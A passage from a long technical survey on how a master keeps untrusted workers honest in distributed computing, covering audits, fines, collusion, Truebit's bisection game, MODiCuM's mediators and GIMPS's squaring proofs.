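Choosing the same few workers every time is riskier when they collude. If each task goes to five workers chosen at random from 99, an attacker with five accounts receives every copy about once in 71.5 million tasks. Under BOINC's formula, an attacker whose five accounts are the first to pass ten audits receives every copy of every task. Only audits can then expose a bogus answer, and by then the master audits 1 percent of rounds. A master could reduce the risk by always giving one copy to a worker chosen at random.

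In simulations with pools of 5, 9 and 99 workers, the BOINC and exponential formulas also needed more audits at first as the pool grew, because the master had to test more workers before it found good ones. In this early phase, the BOINC formula let through almost no wrong answers but needed at least twice as many audits as the exponential one. Pool size had no clear effect on the linear formula.

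### Workers who punish each other

In Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues (2015), *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing*, the workers themselves respond to cheating. The master sends each task to *n* workers, audits with probability *p* and otherwise pays only the workers whose answer is in the majority. After every round, it announces how many different answers it received. All workers compute until they learn that the answers differed, and from then on they all cheat. The paper treats this as a repeated game, in which a worker considers how its choice now will affect what the others do later.

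When an audit exposes several cheats, the fine for each is *f* multiplied by the number of cheats. The scheme requires an audit rate between

*c* / (*r* + *f*⌈*n*/2⌉) and (*r* + *c*) / (2*r* + *nf*),

where ⌈*n*/2⌉ is half of *n* rounded up. With nine workers, *r* = 10, *c* = 4 and *f* = 30, the range is 2.5 to 4.8 percent. The upper limit exists because the workers' threat to cheat has to be believable. If the master audited more often, a worker would do better to compute even when all the others were cheating, and nobody would carry out the threat.

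The low audit rate depends heavily on the fines. If all nine workers cheat and the master audits, each owes 270. At an audit rate of 3 percent, a worker then expects 1.6 per round, compared with 6 when everyone computes, so the group does better by staying honest. If the master can collect only 30 from each worker, each expects 8.8 when all cheat, so the group would rather cheat. The threat of punishment doesn't deter this, because nobody has broken the workers' agreement.

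Majority payment already deters a worker from cheating alone, and the punishment can do a lot of damage when a faulty computer causes a wrong answer. At the average error rate of 0.22 percent that Kondo and colleagues measured, someone in a group of nine would return a wrong answer about once every 50 rounds, and every worker would then start cheating as punishment. Fernández Anta and colleagues note that the punishment needs to last only long enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

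They also analyse a version in which workers agree to cheat with a small probability. The master publishes each answer and how many workers gave it, and the workers punish the group if the number of wrong answers is improbably high or low. In simulations of 200 rounds, five of nine workers began by cheating at least half the time. The master received correct answers about as often as with the learning workers, and more often when the five cheated almost every time. The simulation assumed that the five returned to the agreed behaviour after one round of punishment. This assumption largely determines how quickly the group recovers.

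## What if some workers are malicious or their machines faulty?

The threshold *c*/(*r* + *f*) deters a worker whose only motive for cheating is to save the cost of computing. A malicious worker also gains from the wrong answer itself. If a wrong answer that gets past the master is worth *G* to the worker, honest work pays better only when

*p* > (*c* + *G*) / (*r* + *f* + *G*).

With *r* = 10, *c* = 4, *f* = 30 and *G* = 100, the master has to audit 74 percent of results instead of 10 percent. It could keep auditing 10 percent and raise the fine to 930, but it rarely knows *G*. With a fixed fine, the required audit rate approaches 100 percent as *G* grows. Fines also don't prevent errors by faulty computers.

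### Honest, rational and malicious workers together

*Algorithmic Mechanisms for Internet-based Master-Worker Computing with Untrusted and Selfish Workers* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2010) models a pool in which a share *g* of the workers always cheat, a share *h* never do, and the rest are rational. The master and the workers know these shares but not which workers are of which type. The master sends a task to an odd number of workers and audits with probability *p*, whether or not their answers agree. If it does not audit, it accepts the majority answer. The model uses the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same.

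The master first sets a limit on how often it will accept a wrong answer, then minimises its costs. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and each task goes to three workers. If malicious and rational workers together make up less than about 5.9 percent of the pool, majority voting stays within the limit without audits or fines, even if every rational worker cheats.

Fernández Anta and colleagues prove that if there are more rational workers than that, the master must either make honesty the only equilibrium or audit often enough to stay within the limit even if all the rational workers cheat. This is because any equilibrium with some cheating exists alongside one in which they all cheat.

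A master that pays everyone it has not caught needs the usual audit rate of just over 10 percent. If it pays only the majority, the rate depends on how many workers are always honest, as the table shows for three workers per task.

| Workers who are always honest | Audit rate when the master pays only the majority |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 0 |

When more than half of the workers are reliably honest, majority payment therefore needs fewer audits than paying everyone. Above 70 percent, a rational worker expects the others to be right often enough that it does the computation even if the master never audits.

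Incentives alone cannot keep wrong results within the 1 percent limit if more than 5.9 percent of the workers are malicious. With 10 percent malicious, a majority of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time even when everyone else is honest. The master can then audit more or use more workers. If 70 percent of the workers are rational and 20 percent always honest, the rule from Fernández Anta and colleagues sets the audit rate at 98.9 percent, because it is calculated as if every rational worker cheats. But a master that pays everyone keeps the rational workers honest at any audit rate above 10 percent, so auditing 64 percent of tasks is enough to reach the limit.

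Their master also audits regardless of whether the answers agree, even though agreement is useful information. If 10 percent of workers are malicious and the master sends each task to two workers, then audits every mismatch and a tenth of the matches, it audits 26 percent of tasks and accepts a wrong answer 0.9 percent of the time. The table compares the costs per task with the same 10 percent of malicious workers, ignoring fines and withheld rewards.

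| Arrangement | Audit rate | Cost if an audit costs 5 | Cost if an audit costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 90% | 14.50 | 100.00 |
| Three workers, random audits | 64% | 33.20 | 94.30 |
| Five workers, random audits | 10% | 50.50 | 60.00 |
| Two workers, mismatches and a tenth of matches audited | 26% | 21.30 | 46.20 |

When all workers are rational, assigning extra workers to every task mostly wastes money. Extra workers can be worth their cost when some workers are malicious and audits are expensive. At an audit cost of 100, a master that hires a single worker saves nothing compared with doing the task itself.

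### Volunteers, contractors and lost replies

Fernández Anta and colleagues apply their model to volunteers and to paid contractors. They again treat *c* as zero for volunteers, so the rational ones need almost no auditing to stay honest and only the malicious ones matter. The master's expected profit changes linearly with the audit rate, so the master does best by auditing either as little as the workers' incentives allow or everything.

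Suppose the master gains 100 from a right answer, loses 90 from a wrong one and pays 5 for an audit, and 5 percent of volunteers are malicious. With one volunteer per task and no audits, wrong answers cost the master 9.5 per task on average, so it does better to audit everything, which here means doing all the work itself. With three volunteers per task, wrong answers cost only 1.4 per task, and the master does best not to audit.

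For contractors, the same figures with *r* = 10, *c* = 4 and payment only after an audit give the master a profit of 85.8 per task if it hires three workers and audits 40 percent of tasks, and 66.5 if it audits all of them. With a single worker, it would make slightly more, 88.5, but 3 percent of the answers would be wrong instead of 0.4 percent. That profit already includes the loss from wrong answers, so the master would hire three workers only if it had promised its customers a lower error rate.

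All of this assumes that every reply arrives. A later version of the model, in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Master-Worker Internet-Based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2014), allows for unavailable workers and lost messages. Missing replies affect the vote. If each reply arrives 80 percent of the time, a master that sends a task to three workers gets all three replies only about half the time. Sending the task to five workers gives it at least three replies 94 percent of the time.

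It also affects incentives, since a worker whose reply gets lost has paid for the computation and earns nothing. If replies arrive with probability *s*, honest work pays better than cheating only when

*p* > *c* / (*s*(*r* + *f*)).

At 80 percent, the required audit rate rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. The master also has to pay more than 5 per task, instead of more than 4, for the job to be worth taking.

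A master can rely on voting alone if it treats every worker as either good or faulty and less than half are faulty. *Reliable Internet-based Master-Worker Computing in the Presence of Malicious Workers* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2012) studies this case when replies can be lost. It gives two algorithms that, under certain conditions, send the task to a number of workers within a constant factor of the smallest possible. But the paper assumes a fixed probability that a worker is faulty, which would be too optimistic if rational workers noticed that nobody was auditing.

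### How much sabotage a worker can afford

Fines limit the damage even when they don't deter. Belenkiy and colleagues let only workers who can pay the fine take tasks, so a saboteur must do some honest work to cover its fines. They describe the size of the fine by a deterrent factor *d*, defined by *f*/*r* = *d*/*p*, and show that a saboteur can return wrong answers on at most a share

1 / (*p* + *d*)

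of its tasks. This is the same as *r*/(*p*(*r* + *f*)). On each bogus result the saboteur expects to lose the reward and the fine with probability *p*, and its income is at most *r* per task.

Fines high enough to deter rational workers may not limit a saboteur. With *r* = 10, *f* = 30 and *p* = 10 percent, a worker that fakes every task still earns an average of 6 per task. Even the higher fine that Belenkiy and colleagues recommend when the master doesn't know *c* only reduces that worker's average income to zero, so it could go on faking forever.

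If the master instead audits 20 percent of results and fines 250, *d* is 5 and a saboteur can fake at most 19 percent of its tasks. Audits catch a fifth of the fakes. If 5 percent of the workers are malicious, about 0.8 percent of accepted results are wrong, compared with 4 percent if the saboteurs could afford to fake everything. If 20 percent of the workers are malicious, about 3 percent of accepted results are wrong.

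The limit fails if the saboteur can top up its balance with outside money. It then loses 42 on each fake, or about 53 for each one that goes undetected, and someone with a lot to gain from a wrong answer might well pay that.

Colluders are harder to contain. If the master sends each task to *m* workers and checks results only when they differ, colluders can safely fake a task when they hold every copy of it. When a fraction *g* of the workers collude, this happens for a share *g*ᵐ of tasks, or 4 percent with two copies and a fifth of the workers colluding.

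Colluders can also waste the master's time by forcing audits. One colluder who holds a copy of a task sends a wrong answer, while the others collect their rewards. Belenkiy and colleagues prove that colluders can force audits on at most a share *pgm*/(*p* + *d*) of tasks. With a fifth of the workers, two copies per task and a reward of 10, colluders earn an average of 4 per task. Each forced audit costs them that reward and the fine of 250, so they can afford one about every 65 tasks. At a fine of 30, they could force one every ten tasks. With the fine at 250, a third copy would reduce wrong answers from 4 to 0.8 percent of tasks but raise forced audits from 1.5 to 2.3 percent.

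Belenkiy and colleagues conclude that two workers per task and a fine of at most 25 times the reward are usually enough. They put the extra checking at about 5 percent when 5 percent of the workers are malicious. By their own bound, it is at most 1.7 percent at the same settings, so the real burden should be lighter.

### Honest computers that disagree

Some wrong results are accidental. Christoforou (2017), in *Achieving Reliability and Fairness in Online Task Computing Environments*, calls undetected hardware and software failures the most trivial reason for wrong results, and analyses a model in which well-meaning workers sometimes err. LHC@home, a volunteer project at CERN, runs every case twice and accepts the results if they are identical. One of its developers wrote in *Results discrepancies* that a result that disagrees with the others usually comes from a hardware error, such as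 an overclocked processor.

The project assumed that two computers would almost never make the same mistake, but the developer found a case in which two did. When the developer reran the case on different systems and with different compilers, the results all agreed with each other and contradicted the two computers' answer, yet both computers appeared to be fine.

Some kinds of hardware are less reliable than others. A contributor to *Quorum of one* reported that Einstein@home's pulsar search, which runs largely on graphics cards, had 20 times as many invalid results as its other searches. The scientists behind the project's gravitational-wave search had voted at least twice against accepting results from reliable computers without having a second computer repeat the work.

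Two computers can also disagree when both are working correctly. A computer stores most decimal numbers approximately, to about sixteen digits, and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. On most machines, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Compilers may reorder sums, and mathematical libraries may round functions such as sine differently. In a simulation where small differences double at each step, a difference in the sixteenth digit reaches the first digit after about 53 steps.

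The master can try to make every computer return the same digits by controlling the compiler, its settings and the mathematical library. According to *Job replication*, this is difficult and usually slows the program down. The master can also accept two answers that differ by less than some tolerance, but this fails in most physical simulations, where rounding differences grow. A wide tolerance also helps cheaters. If a lazy worker knows that the answer lies between 0 and 100, and the master accepts anything within 5 of the right value, a guess has about a 10 percent chance of passing.

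BOINC's main alternative is homogeneous redundancy, which *Homogeneous Redundancy* (Taufer, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) presented as a way to protect molecular simulations. After the server sends one copy of a job to a computer, it sends the others only to computers of the same class. An early version, described in BOINC's *Homogeneous redundancy*, matched computers by operating system and processor manufacturer. Projects can now choose between about 80 narrow classes and about 15 broad ones, according to BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy*. Within a class, honest answers should match exactly, so the server can reject any difference.

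The method solved a problem at a volunteer project run from the University of Trento. In *Validation problems (update)*, valterc (2014), a project administrator, explained that results from Windows computers differed slightly from the others and failed the comparison, although both were correct. The project separated the two groups and kept its exact comparison. These classes don't distinguish jobs run on a graphics card from those run on the main processor, so BOINC can also tie all copies of a job to one version of the program (BOINC, *Homogeneous App Version*).

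Similar computers also share faults. Two Pentiums with the division bug discovered in 1994 would return the same wrong quotient, so comparing their results would not reveal the error. The master could catch such errors by occasionally repeating a job on a different class of computer and accepting small differences between the results.

Classes also make collusion easier. Suppose a project has 100,000 computers in 80 classes of equal size, and an attacker has 125 accounts. If the accounts are spread over the whole project, they receive both copies of about one task in 640,000. If the attacker puts them all in one class, they make up a tenth of it and receive both copies of about one task in 8,000, which is 80 times as many. The attacker may not need 125 similar computers, because each client reports its own hardware to the server.

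### Fines for honest mistakes

If a worker computes every task but gets a share *w* of them wrong, it expects to lose *wp*(*r* + *f*) per task in rewards and fines. The job is worth taking only if this is less than its profit of *r* − *c*, which requires

*w* < (*r* − *c*) / (*p*(*r* + *f*)).

At an audit rate of 10 percent and a fine of 30, the expected loss per task never exceeds 4, so even a very unreliable computer earns its owner something. At an audit rate of 20 percent and a fine of 250, a computer with the average error rate in the XtremLab measurements, 0.22 percent, loses its owner only 0.11 per task. The worst computer measured, with an error rate of nearly 10 percent, would lose its owner about 5 of the 6 it could otherwise earn per task.

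The loss is greater when the master recomputes every mismatch, because a wrong answer then almost always leads to a fine. The owner of the average computer would lose 0.57 per task, and anyone with an error rate above 2.3 percent would do better to leave. This partly helps the master, since the worst machines leave and some owners may stop overclocking, but a fine won't help an owner who can't find the fault.

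Limiting saboteurs conflicts with sparing unlucky workers, because both depend on *p*(*r* + *f*). A saboteur can afford to fake a share *r*/(*p*(*r* + *f*)) of its tasks, while an honest worker can afford errors on a share (*r* − *c*)/(*p*(*r* + *f*)). With *r* = 10 and *c* = 4, the second share is 60 percent of the first. A master that wants to hold saboteurs to 1 percent will therefore drive away honest workers whose computers err more than 0.6 percent of the time. Those with the average error rate would lose over a third of their profit. Raising the reward relative to the cost narrows the gap, but the honest worker's share can never exceed the saboteur's.

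The master may also fine workers for correct answers if it hasn't dealt with rounding differences. If it recomputes a mismatched task on Linux and demands an exact match, it may fine a Windows user for a correct answer on nearly every task they share with a Linux user. Before it introduces fines, the master should therefore give each task only to computers of the same class, and audit the results on that class too.

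Honest workers can also be fined when cheats outvote them, but only under one of the four payment rules that Fernández Anta and colleagues consider for tasks the master doesn't audit.

The master could also forgive each worker's first wrong answer in every hundred audited. This would remove about nine in ten fines for a computer that errs 0.22 percent of the time. Cheats and saboteurs could use the allowance too, but only for about one result in a hundred.

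## What if the workers do not trust the master?

A master who can fine workers for wrong results can cheat by claiming that a correct result failed an audit. In the running example (*r* = 10, *c* = 4, *f* = 30), an honest master pays 10 for a correct result. A dishonest one keeps the 10 and collects the fine of 30, which leaves it 40 better off. The worker ends up with −34 instead of 6.

Letting the master keep the fine gives it a stronger reason to audit, but also a reason to falsely accuse workers of cheating. If the fine goes to somebody else, the master still saves the reward by making a false accusation. Lying becomes unprofitable only if the master also gives up the reward whenever it reports a failed audit.

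*Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (Eisele, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2020) points out that Belenkiy and colleagues do not consider a master who tries to avoid paying, and that the contracts in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* do not allow for a dishonest master either. This omission is reasonable if the master is a well-known company, but in an open market anyone with a PC can hand out tasks, cheat a few workers and come back under a new name.

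### Hiding the payment in the work

A worker could demand payment in advance, but the master would carry all the risk. Carbunar and Tripunitara's *Payments for Outsourced Computations* avoids this by locking the payment inside the task, so that the worker can unlock it only by doing the work.

The method builds on the ringers of Golle and Mironov, the planted keys that a worker finds only by searching its block. The master obtains a payment token from a bank and locks it with a key made from the ringers' results. A worker who finds every ringer can rebuild the key, unlock the token and cash it. As in the bogus-ringer scheme, the worker does not know how many ringers there are. A second lock, which only the bank can open, makes a wrongly unlocked token look the same as a correctly unlocked one, so a worker who stops early cannot tell whether its token is valid. The bank is not involved while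 the worker computes, and the master cannot cancel the payment before the task's deadline.

In the simplest version, the master can still cheat by making one part of the key from a random number instead of a ringer. The worker then searches the whole block and never completes the key. Before starting, the worker can test the master by choosing some parts of the key and asking where they came from. If there are 200 parts and the worker tests ten, it finds a single bad one 5 percent of the time. Testing more parts would help, but each test of a real ringer also shows the worker where that ringer is.

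Carbunar and Tripunitara's second version lets the worker unlock the token with only some of the parts, so one bad part no longer prevents the worker from unlocking it. But the worker can then stop before the end of the block. Their third version splits the payment into shares and hides each behind its own set of ringers. The master opens all but one of the sets for inspection and gives a cryptographic proof that the remaining set is sound. The worker must then search for that set's ringers to get paid.

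The third version was tested on two searches, one for an input that produces a given hash and one related to the abc conjecture in number theory. The bank could process about 100 payments a second. The master and the worker each spent between tens of milliseconds and one second on the extra steps, which is negligible for a task that takes hours. The method needs no fines, but it suits only tasks in which the master can plant ringers. In the first version, at least, the bank pays a worker that has searched the block without checking whether the worker reported its findings to the master.

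### Narrowing a dispute to one step

For other tasks, a smart contract can hold the reward and the deposits in escrow, so that neither side can take the money alone. The contract must also settle disagreements between the master and the worker, but having it repeat a long computation would be too expensive. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes a market called Truebit, in which the contract checks only a single step of the disputed computation.

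1. The master posts the task and pays the reward, plus a tax, into the contract.
2. Workers who have put up a deposit offer to do the task, and a lottery picks one of them.
3. The worker computes the task and posts a hash of its answer.
4. Anyone else with a deposit can act as a verifier, repeat the task and challenge the answer before a deadline.
5. If nobody challenges the answer, the contract pays the worker. If somebody does, the worker and the challenger play a bisection game.

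Suppose the task takes 1,000 steps. The worker posts Merkle roots, which serve as fingerprints of the computer's complete state, for the states after steps 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. The challenger compares these with its own run and names the first that differs, say step 400. The worker then posts fingerprints for steps 310, 320 and so on up to 400, and the challenger names step 370. After one more round, the two agree on the state after step 363 and disagree on the state after step 364. The worker supplies the few memory cells that step 364 uses, with hashes that tie them to the fingerprints, and the contract carries out that step itself.

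The two sides agree on the starting state and disagree about the final one, so they always reach a step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. A worker who lied about the answer must have claimed at least one state that does not follow from the one before it. Anyone who fails to reply in time loses.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the task's length. A task of a trillion steps needs ten rounds if the worker posts sixteen 32-byte fingerprints in each, or about 5 kilobytes in total. But the game takes the two sides much more work than the task itself, and Teutsch and Reitwießner concede that it may be impractical for some feasible tasks. They also assume that nobody can keep a player's messages off the blockchain, since a challenger who cannot get a message through loses by default.

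This game protects the worker as well as the master. A master who wants its money back has to put up a deposit and win a challenge, or wait for another verifier to do so. If the answer was right, the challenger loses its deposit and half of that goes to the worker. If the answer was wrong, the master gets back the reward and tax it paid, and up to half of the worker's deposit goes to the verifiers who challenged the answer.

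### The verifier's dilemma

All of this depends on somebody repeating the task. Suppose a verifier spends *v* = 4 to do so, the same as the worker. If it exposes a bogus answer, it earns a bounty *b* of 15, half of the worker's deposit of 30. The table gives the worker's payoff first and the verifier's second.

| | Verifier checks | Verifier does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker computes** | *r* − *c* = 6, −*v* = −4 | *r* − *c* = 6, 0 |
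| **Worker cheats** | −*f* = −30, *b* − *v* = 11 | *r* = 10, 0 |

If every worker does the computation, checking never earns anything, so nobody checks, and then every worker does better by cheating. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma, and it has no stable outcome in which everyone is honest.

In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The verifier checks with probability *c*/(*r* + *f*), which is 10 percent, and the worker cheats with probability *v*/*b*, or 27 percent. About 24 percent of tasks end with an unchallenged wrong answer. Cheating is far more common than the 5 percent when the master audited without announcing a rate, because the verifier, unlike that master, loses nothing from a wrong answer. A bounty of 150 would reduce cheating to 2.7 percent, but no bounty reduces it to zero.

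The dilemma first came up among blockchain miners, who are supposed to check, without pay, the transactions that others add while racing to add the next batch themselves. A miner who spends a long time checking falls behind. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame this dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin blockchain on 4 July 2015.

### Deliberate errors with prizes

Truebit makes sure there are always some errors for verifiers to find. About once in every thousand tasks, its rules force the worker to submit a wrong answer, and a verifier who challenges it wins a jackpot.

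These errors must be unpredictable to everyone, so the worker posts hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong, before it learns which to submit. The choice depends on a random string the worker committed to in advance and on the hash of the next block in the blockchain. The verifiers learn the string only after they have decided whether to challenge. After a forced error, the worker reveals the other answer, so the master still gets a correct result.

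Each check now gives a verifier a one in a thousand chance of winning the jackpot. If checking costs 4, the verifier must receive at least 4,000 when it wins. The jackpot must be about twice that, or 8,000, because the worker knows that its error was forced and automatically receives a share. When there are *k* claims, each claimant receives the full jackpot divided by 2ᵏ⁻¹. Two claimants get half each and three get a quarter each, so nobody gains by claiming from several accounts.

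The tax pays for these prizes. A jackpot of 8,000 once in a thousand tasks costs an average of 8 per task, twice the cost of computing. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect a tax of between 500 and 5,000 percent of the cost of computing, or 20 to 200 per task in the example, because one verifier is not enough. If honest verifiers pick tasks at random and there are five per task on average, the chance that none of them picks a particular task is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent.

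That is much more checking than it takes to deter a rational worker, for whom a 10 percent chance of detection is enough. Most of Truebit's tax pays for protection against people who want a wrong answer accepted and for giving strangers a reason to rely on the result. A master who needs neither would pay more than necessary.

The jackpot also limits the size of the tasks. Truebit never pays out more than a third of its jackpot fund at once, so a jackpot of 8,000 requires a fund of 24,000. A task that takes a thousand times as long to check would need a fund of 24 million.

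An attacker can also try to drive the verifiers away. It checks tasks until it finds a forced error, then challenges it a hundred times. This shrinks the jackpot to almost nothing for everyone, and verifiers who expected a prize may leave before the attacker posts the bogus answer it wants accepted. Teutsch and Reitwießner's defence is a default strategy in which verifiers keep choosing tasks at random and estimate their income from the tax and the number of other verifiers. This works if enough of them follow it after losing a prize, but verifiers who are there for the money may not.

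### What became of Truebit

Later designs changed how Truebit raised and paid its rewards. In *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019), workers and verifiers stake tokens as deposits, and the system mints new tokens to reward them.

*Truebit Unchained* (Teutsch, Kattan and Sims, 2024) describes Truebit's newer system, which relies on ordinary redundancy. A central server, the Hub, sends each task to several randomly chosen computers. All of them compute it and get paid, so nobody has to hunt for errors in the hope of a prize. If their answers differ, they play the bisection game and the loser pays a penalty. To keep the Hub honest, the system requires it to record every step in a signed transcript, and a computer that the Hub ignores or underpays can post its evidence on a blockchain.

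Security now depends on how many computers get each task. Teutsch and colleagues consider a master who controls 7 percent of the network and conspires with the server that selects the computers. They try 900 timestamps in nine seconds, hoping to draw only their own computers. With eight computers per task, their chance of success is about five in ten million. With two, by the same formula, it would be about 99 percent.

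Truebit ran all the computers itself during the open beta of Truebit Verify and planned to admit independent operators later. Truebit (2025) announced the product's general release that November. On 8 January 2026, attackers took 8,535 ETH, worth about $26.6 million, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). The price of the company's token fell from about $0.16 to less than a hundredth of a cent.

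CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* traces the theft to an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage space and wraps around to a small one. This let an attacker create tokens for nothing and exchange them for the ETH. The attack did not exploit the bisection game, but it shows that deposits held in escrow by a smart contract are only as safe as the contract's code.

### A mediator that both sides choose

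Eisele and colleagues think Truebit does more checking than most masters want. Truebit has to convince everyone who might ever rely on an answer, but a master who wants a protein folded only has to convince itself. The researchers' system, MODiCuM, sends disputes to a mediator that both the master and the worker have listed as trustworthy. The mediator repeats the whole task, so the two sides do not need the bisection game.

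The master and the worker each put a deposit of the same size in a smart contract. If the worker posts no result in time, the master can claim the estimated price of the job from the worker's deposit. If the master does not respond to a result, the worker can accept it on the master's behalf after a waiting period and collect its pay. A master who rejects a result must call the mediator, and whoever is at fault pays the mediator and compensates the other side.

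A master could cheat this system with a task that does not always give the same answer. Eisele and colleagues describe a program that computes a whole number and sometimes flips its sign. The master can use the number whatever its sign. When the worker returns a negative number, the master calls it wrong and hopes that the mediator's run comes out positive. The mediator therefore runs the task several times and blames the master if the results differ. The worker must also run the task in isolation, without access to the network or the time of day. Otherwise the program could detect whose computer it was on and give the mediator a different answer.

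If the mediator runs the job twice, a program that flips the sign half the time would let the master cheat the worker on one job in eight, but the master would lose its deposit on three in eight. Eisele and colleagues set the penalty at 50 times the price of the job. By their formulas, a master then does best to let its programs misbehave no more than about 1 percent of the time, and on a job priced at 10 this cheating earns it less than 0.1 on average.

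In return for this protection, the worker locks up a deposit of more than 520 to earn a profit of 6. The large deposit also lets the master audit rarely. Eisele and colleagues calculate that the master has to check about 2 percent of results and the mediator has to step in for at most 0.02 percent.

Workers may still cheat despite these low figures, because the master in MODiCuM does not commit to an audit rate. Unless checks are very cheap for the master, the worker may choose at random whether to cheat and the master whether to check, as in the verifier's dilemma. By the formula for this equilibrium, if an honest master pays 5 per check, a worker would cheat on about a quarter of jobs priced at 10. The master could prevent this by committing to audit slightly more than 2 percent of results.

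The mediator could also conspire with the master to take a worker's deposit. Eisele and colleagues argue that this could happen only once per worker, because the victim would then drop the mediator from its list, and that a mediator needs a good reputation to stay in business. They leave the formal proof to later work. A worker who loses 520 needs 87 honest jobs to earn it back, so it should choose its mediators carefully.

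They built a prototype on a private Ethereum network, with 32 small single-board computers acting as masters, workers and mediator. The table gives the measured costs at September 2019 Ethereum and Amazon prices.

| Cost of using MODiCuM | Measured value |
|---|---|
| Master's blockchain fees for an undisputed job | 592,000 gas, or $0.168 |
| Master's blockchain fees for a disputed job | 991,000 gas |
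| Mediator's fee for posting its verdict | 187,000 gas |
| Delay added to each job | about 52 seconds |
| Increase in running time on a computer vision test | about 4% |

Ethereum's fee for one undisputed job would have paid for about six hours on a comparable machine from Amazon. The electricity to run one of the small computers for those six hours cost $0.0016. The market is therefore worthwhile only for jobs that run much longer than six hours, or on a blockchain with lower fees.

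### Blockchains that settle disputes this way

The bisection game is now used mainly in optimistic rollups, blockchains that process transactions on their own computers and post the results to Ethereum. An operator posts a result with a deposit, and Ethereum accepts it if nobody challenges it within a set period. If somebody challenges it, the two sides narrow the disagreement to one step, which a contract on Ethereum runs. Truebit claims to have laid the groundwork for these systems.

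Rollups can do without forced errors because their users have money at stake. A user with a large balance would lose it if the operator posted a false result, so they have their own *L* and a reason to check. One such user checking is enough to protect everyone else. Teutsch and Reitwießner considered letting each interested party bring its own verifier and thought this good enough for some uses, but not for a general market in which people rely on old results they had no part in.

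Short cryptographic proofs may replace the long exchange of fingerprints. Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026) reports that on 3 December Optimism, which publishes software for building rollups, released programs that settle disputes with such a proof. The article found no evidence that withdrawals from Optimism's own main chain had changed. Maldonado's *¿Qué son las ZK Proofs* (2026) describes rollups as migrating to these proofs. The older exchange has the advantage of needing only hashes and digital signatures, whereas some of the newer proofs rely on a curve that the Ethereum Foundation declared insecure on 6 December, as White reported in *Assume it's cooked*.

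### Rented machines that run AI models

Networks that rent out machines to run AI models face distrust on both sides, since a customer could reject a good answer to avoid paying. If the two sides disagree about the result of a random check like VeriLLM's, the bisection game could settle the dispute.

Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and Teutsch and Reitwießner use a matrix product as their first example of the game. The challenger disputes one entry in the product and posts the running totals of the sum that produces it. To defend its answer, the worker must point to a total that does not follow from the one before, and the contract checks only that step, which is one multiplication and one addition. If the matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion such steps, and the challenger posts about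 4,000 numbers.

If two honest machines round differently, they would disagree in the game about a step at which neither cheated, and one would lose its deposit. Before anyone runs the task, Truebit Verify adds code to the program that makes its decimal arithmetic come out the same on every computer. The computers run a fast compiled version and switch to a slower, step-by-step one only during a dispute. MODiCuM accepts programs that make random choices, as AI models do when they pick words, if the worker records the choices so that the mediator can repeat them. The record does not remove rounding differences between graphics cards, so a network may still have to accept answers that are close but not identical.

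Fees are the other obstacle. At MODiCuM's 2019 prices, each undisputed job cost the master 17 cents, far more than most single answers from an AI model are worth. A network would have to cover thousands of answers with one commitment or use the game only for long jobs, such as training a model.

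## Can a worker prove that its result is correct?

For some tasks, a worker can send a short proof along with its answer. The master checks the proof with far less computing than the task took, and a worker who skipped the task cannot feasibly produce one. A master that pays only for results with valid proofs needs no fines, and a worker gains nothing by opening more accounts. The computing needed to make the proof ranges from a tiny fraction of the task's to many times the task's.

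### Why GIMPS ran every test twice

GIMPS looks for primes of the form 2ⁿ − 1. Until 2018 it used the Lucas–Lehmer test, which starts from 4 and repeatedly squares the current value, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 2ⁿ − 1. If the remainder is zero after *n* − 2 rounds, 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. For 2⁷ − 1, or 127, the values are 4, 14, 67, 42, 111 and 0. Exponents now exceed 100 million, and ringers don't work for this kind of computation because each round depends on the result of the one before.

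A bare answer of "not prime" would be almost no evidence that the worker had done the test. By the formula in GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, a number with an exponent near 140 million and no factor below 2⁷³ has about one chance in 1.1 million of being prime, so a worker who skipped the test and answered "not prime" would almost always be right. If *c* is 4, the reward and fine together would have to exceed 4 million to deter a lazy worker, even if the master rechecked every result.

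GIMPS therefore asked volunteers for the last 64 bits of the final remainder, which nobody can guess. A second volunteer repeated the whole test, and GIMPS accepted the result if the two remainders matched. About 1.5 percent of the tests that reported no serious error were wrong, as were about half of those that reported one. The second test usually came about eight years after the first, so during that time a volunteer who invented a remainder could have kept the credit, and a prime that a faulty computer missed would have stayed hidden.

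### A chain of squarings that comes with a proof

In 2018 GIMPS switched to a simpler test, which starts from 3 and only squares. If 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, the remainder after *n* squarings is 9. Any other remainder proves that the number is not prime. The volunteer's program also runs a check devised by Robert Gerbicz, which catches nearly all hardware errors during the test. GIMPS kept the second test because a volunteer could still forge a result.

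The replacement for the second test came from cryptography. *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* (Pietrzak, 2019) showed how to prove the result of a long chain of squarings, a method intended for the Chia blockchain. Mihai Preda, who writes GIMPS's software for graphics cards, found the paper and saw that GIMPS could use its method.

Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring *x* a total of *T* times gives *y*.

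1. The volunteer sends the midpoint *z*, the value after *T*/2 squarings. There are now two shorter claims, one that *x* leads to *z* and one that *z* leads to *y*.
2. A random number *j* merges them into a single claim, that squaring *x*ʲ*z* a total of *T*/2 times gives *z*ʲ*y*.
3. The two sides repeat this on the merged claim, halving the chain each time, until it is short enough for the checker to run.

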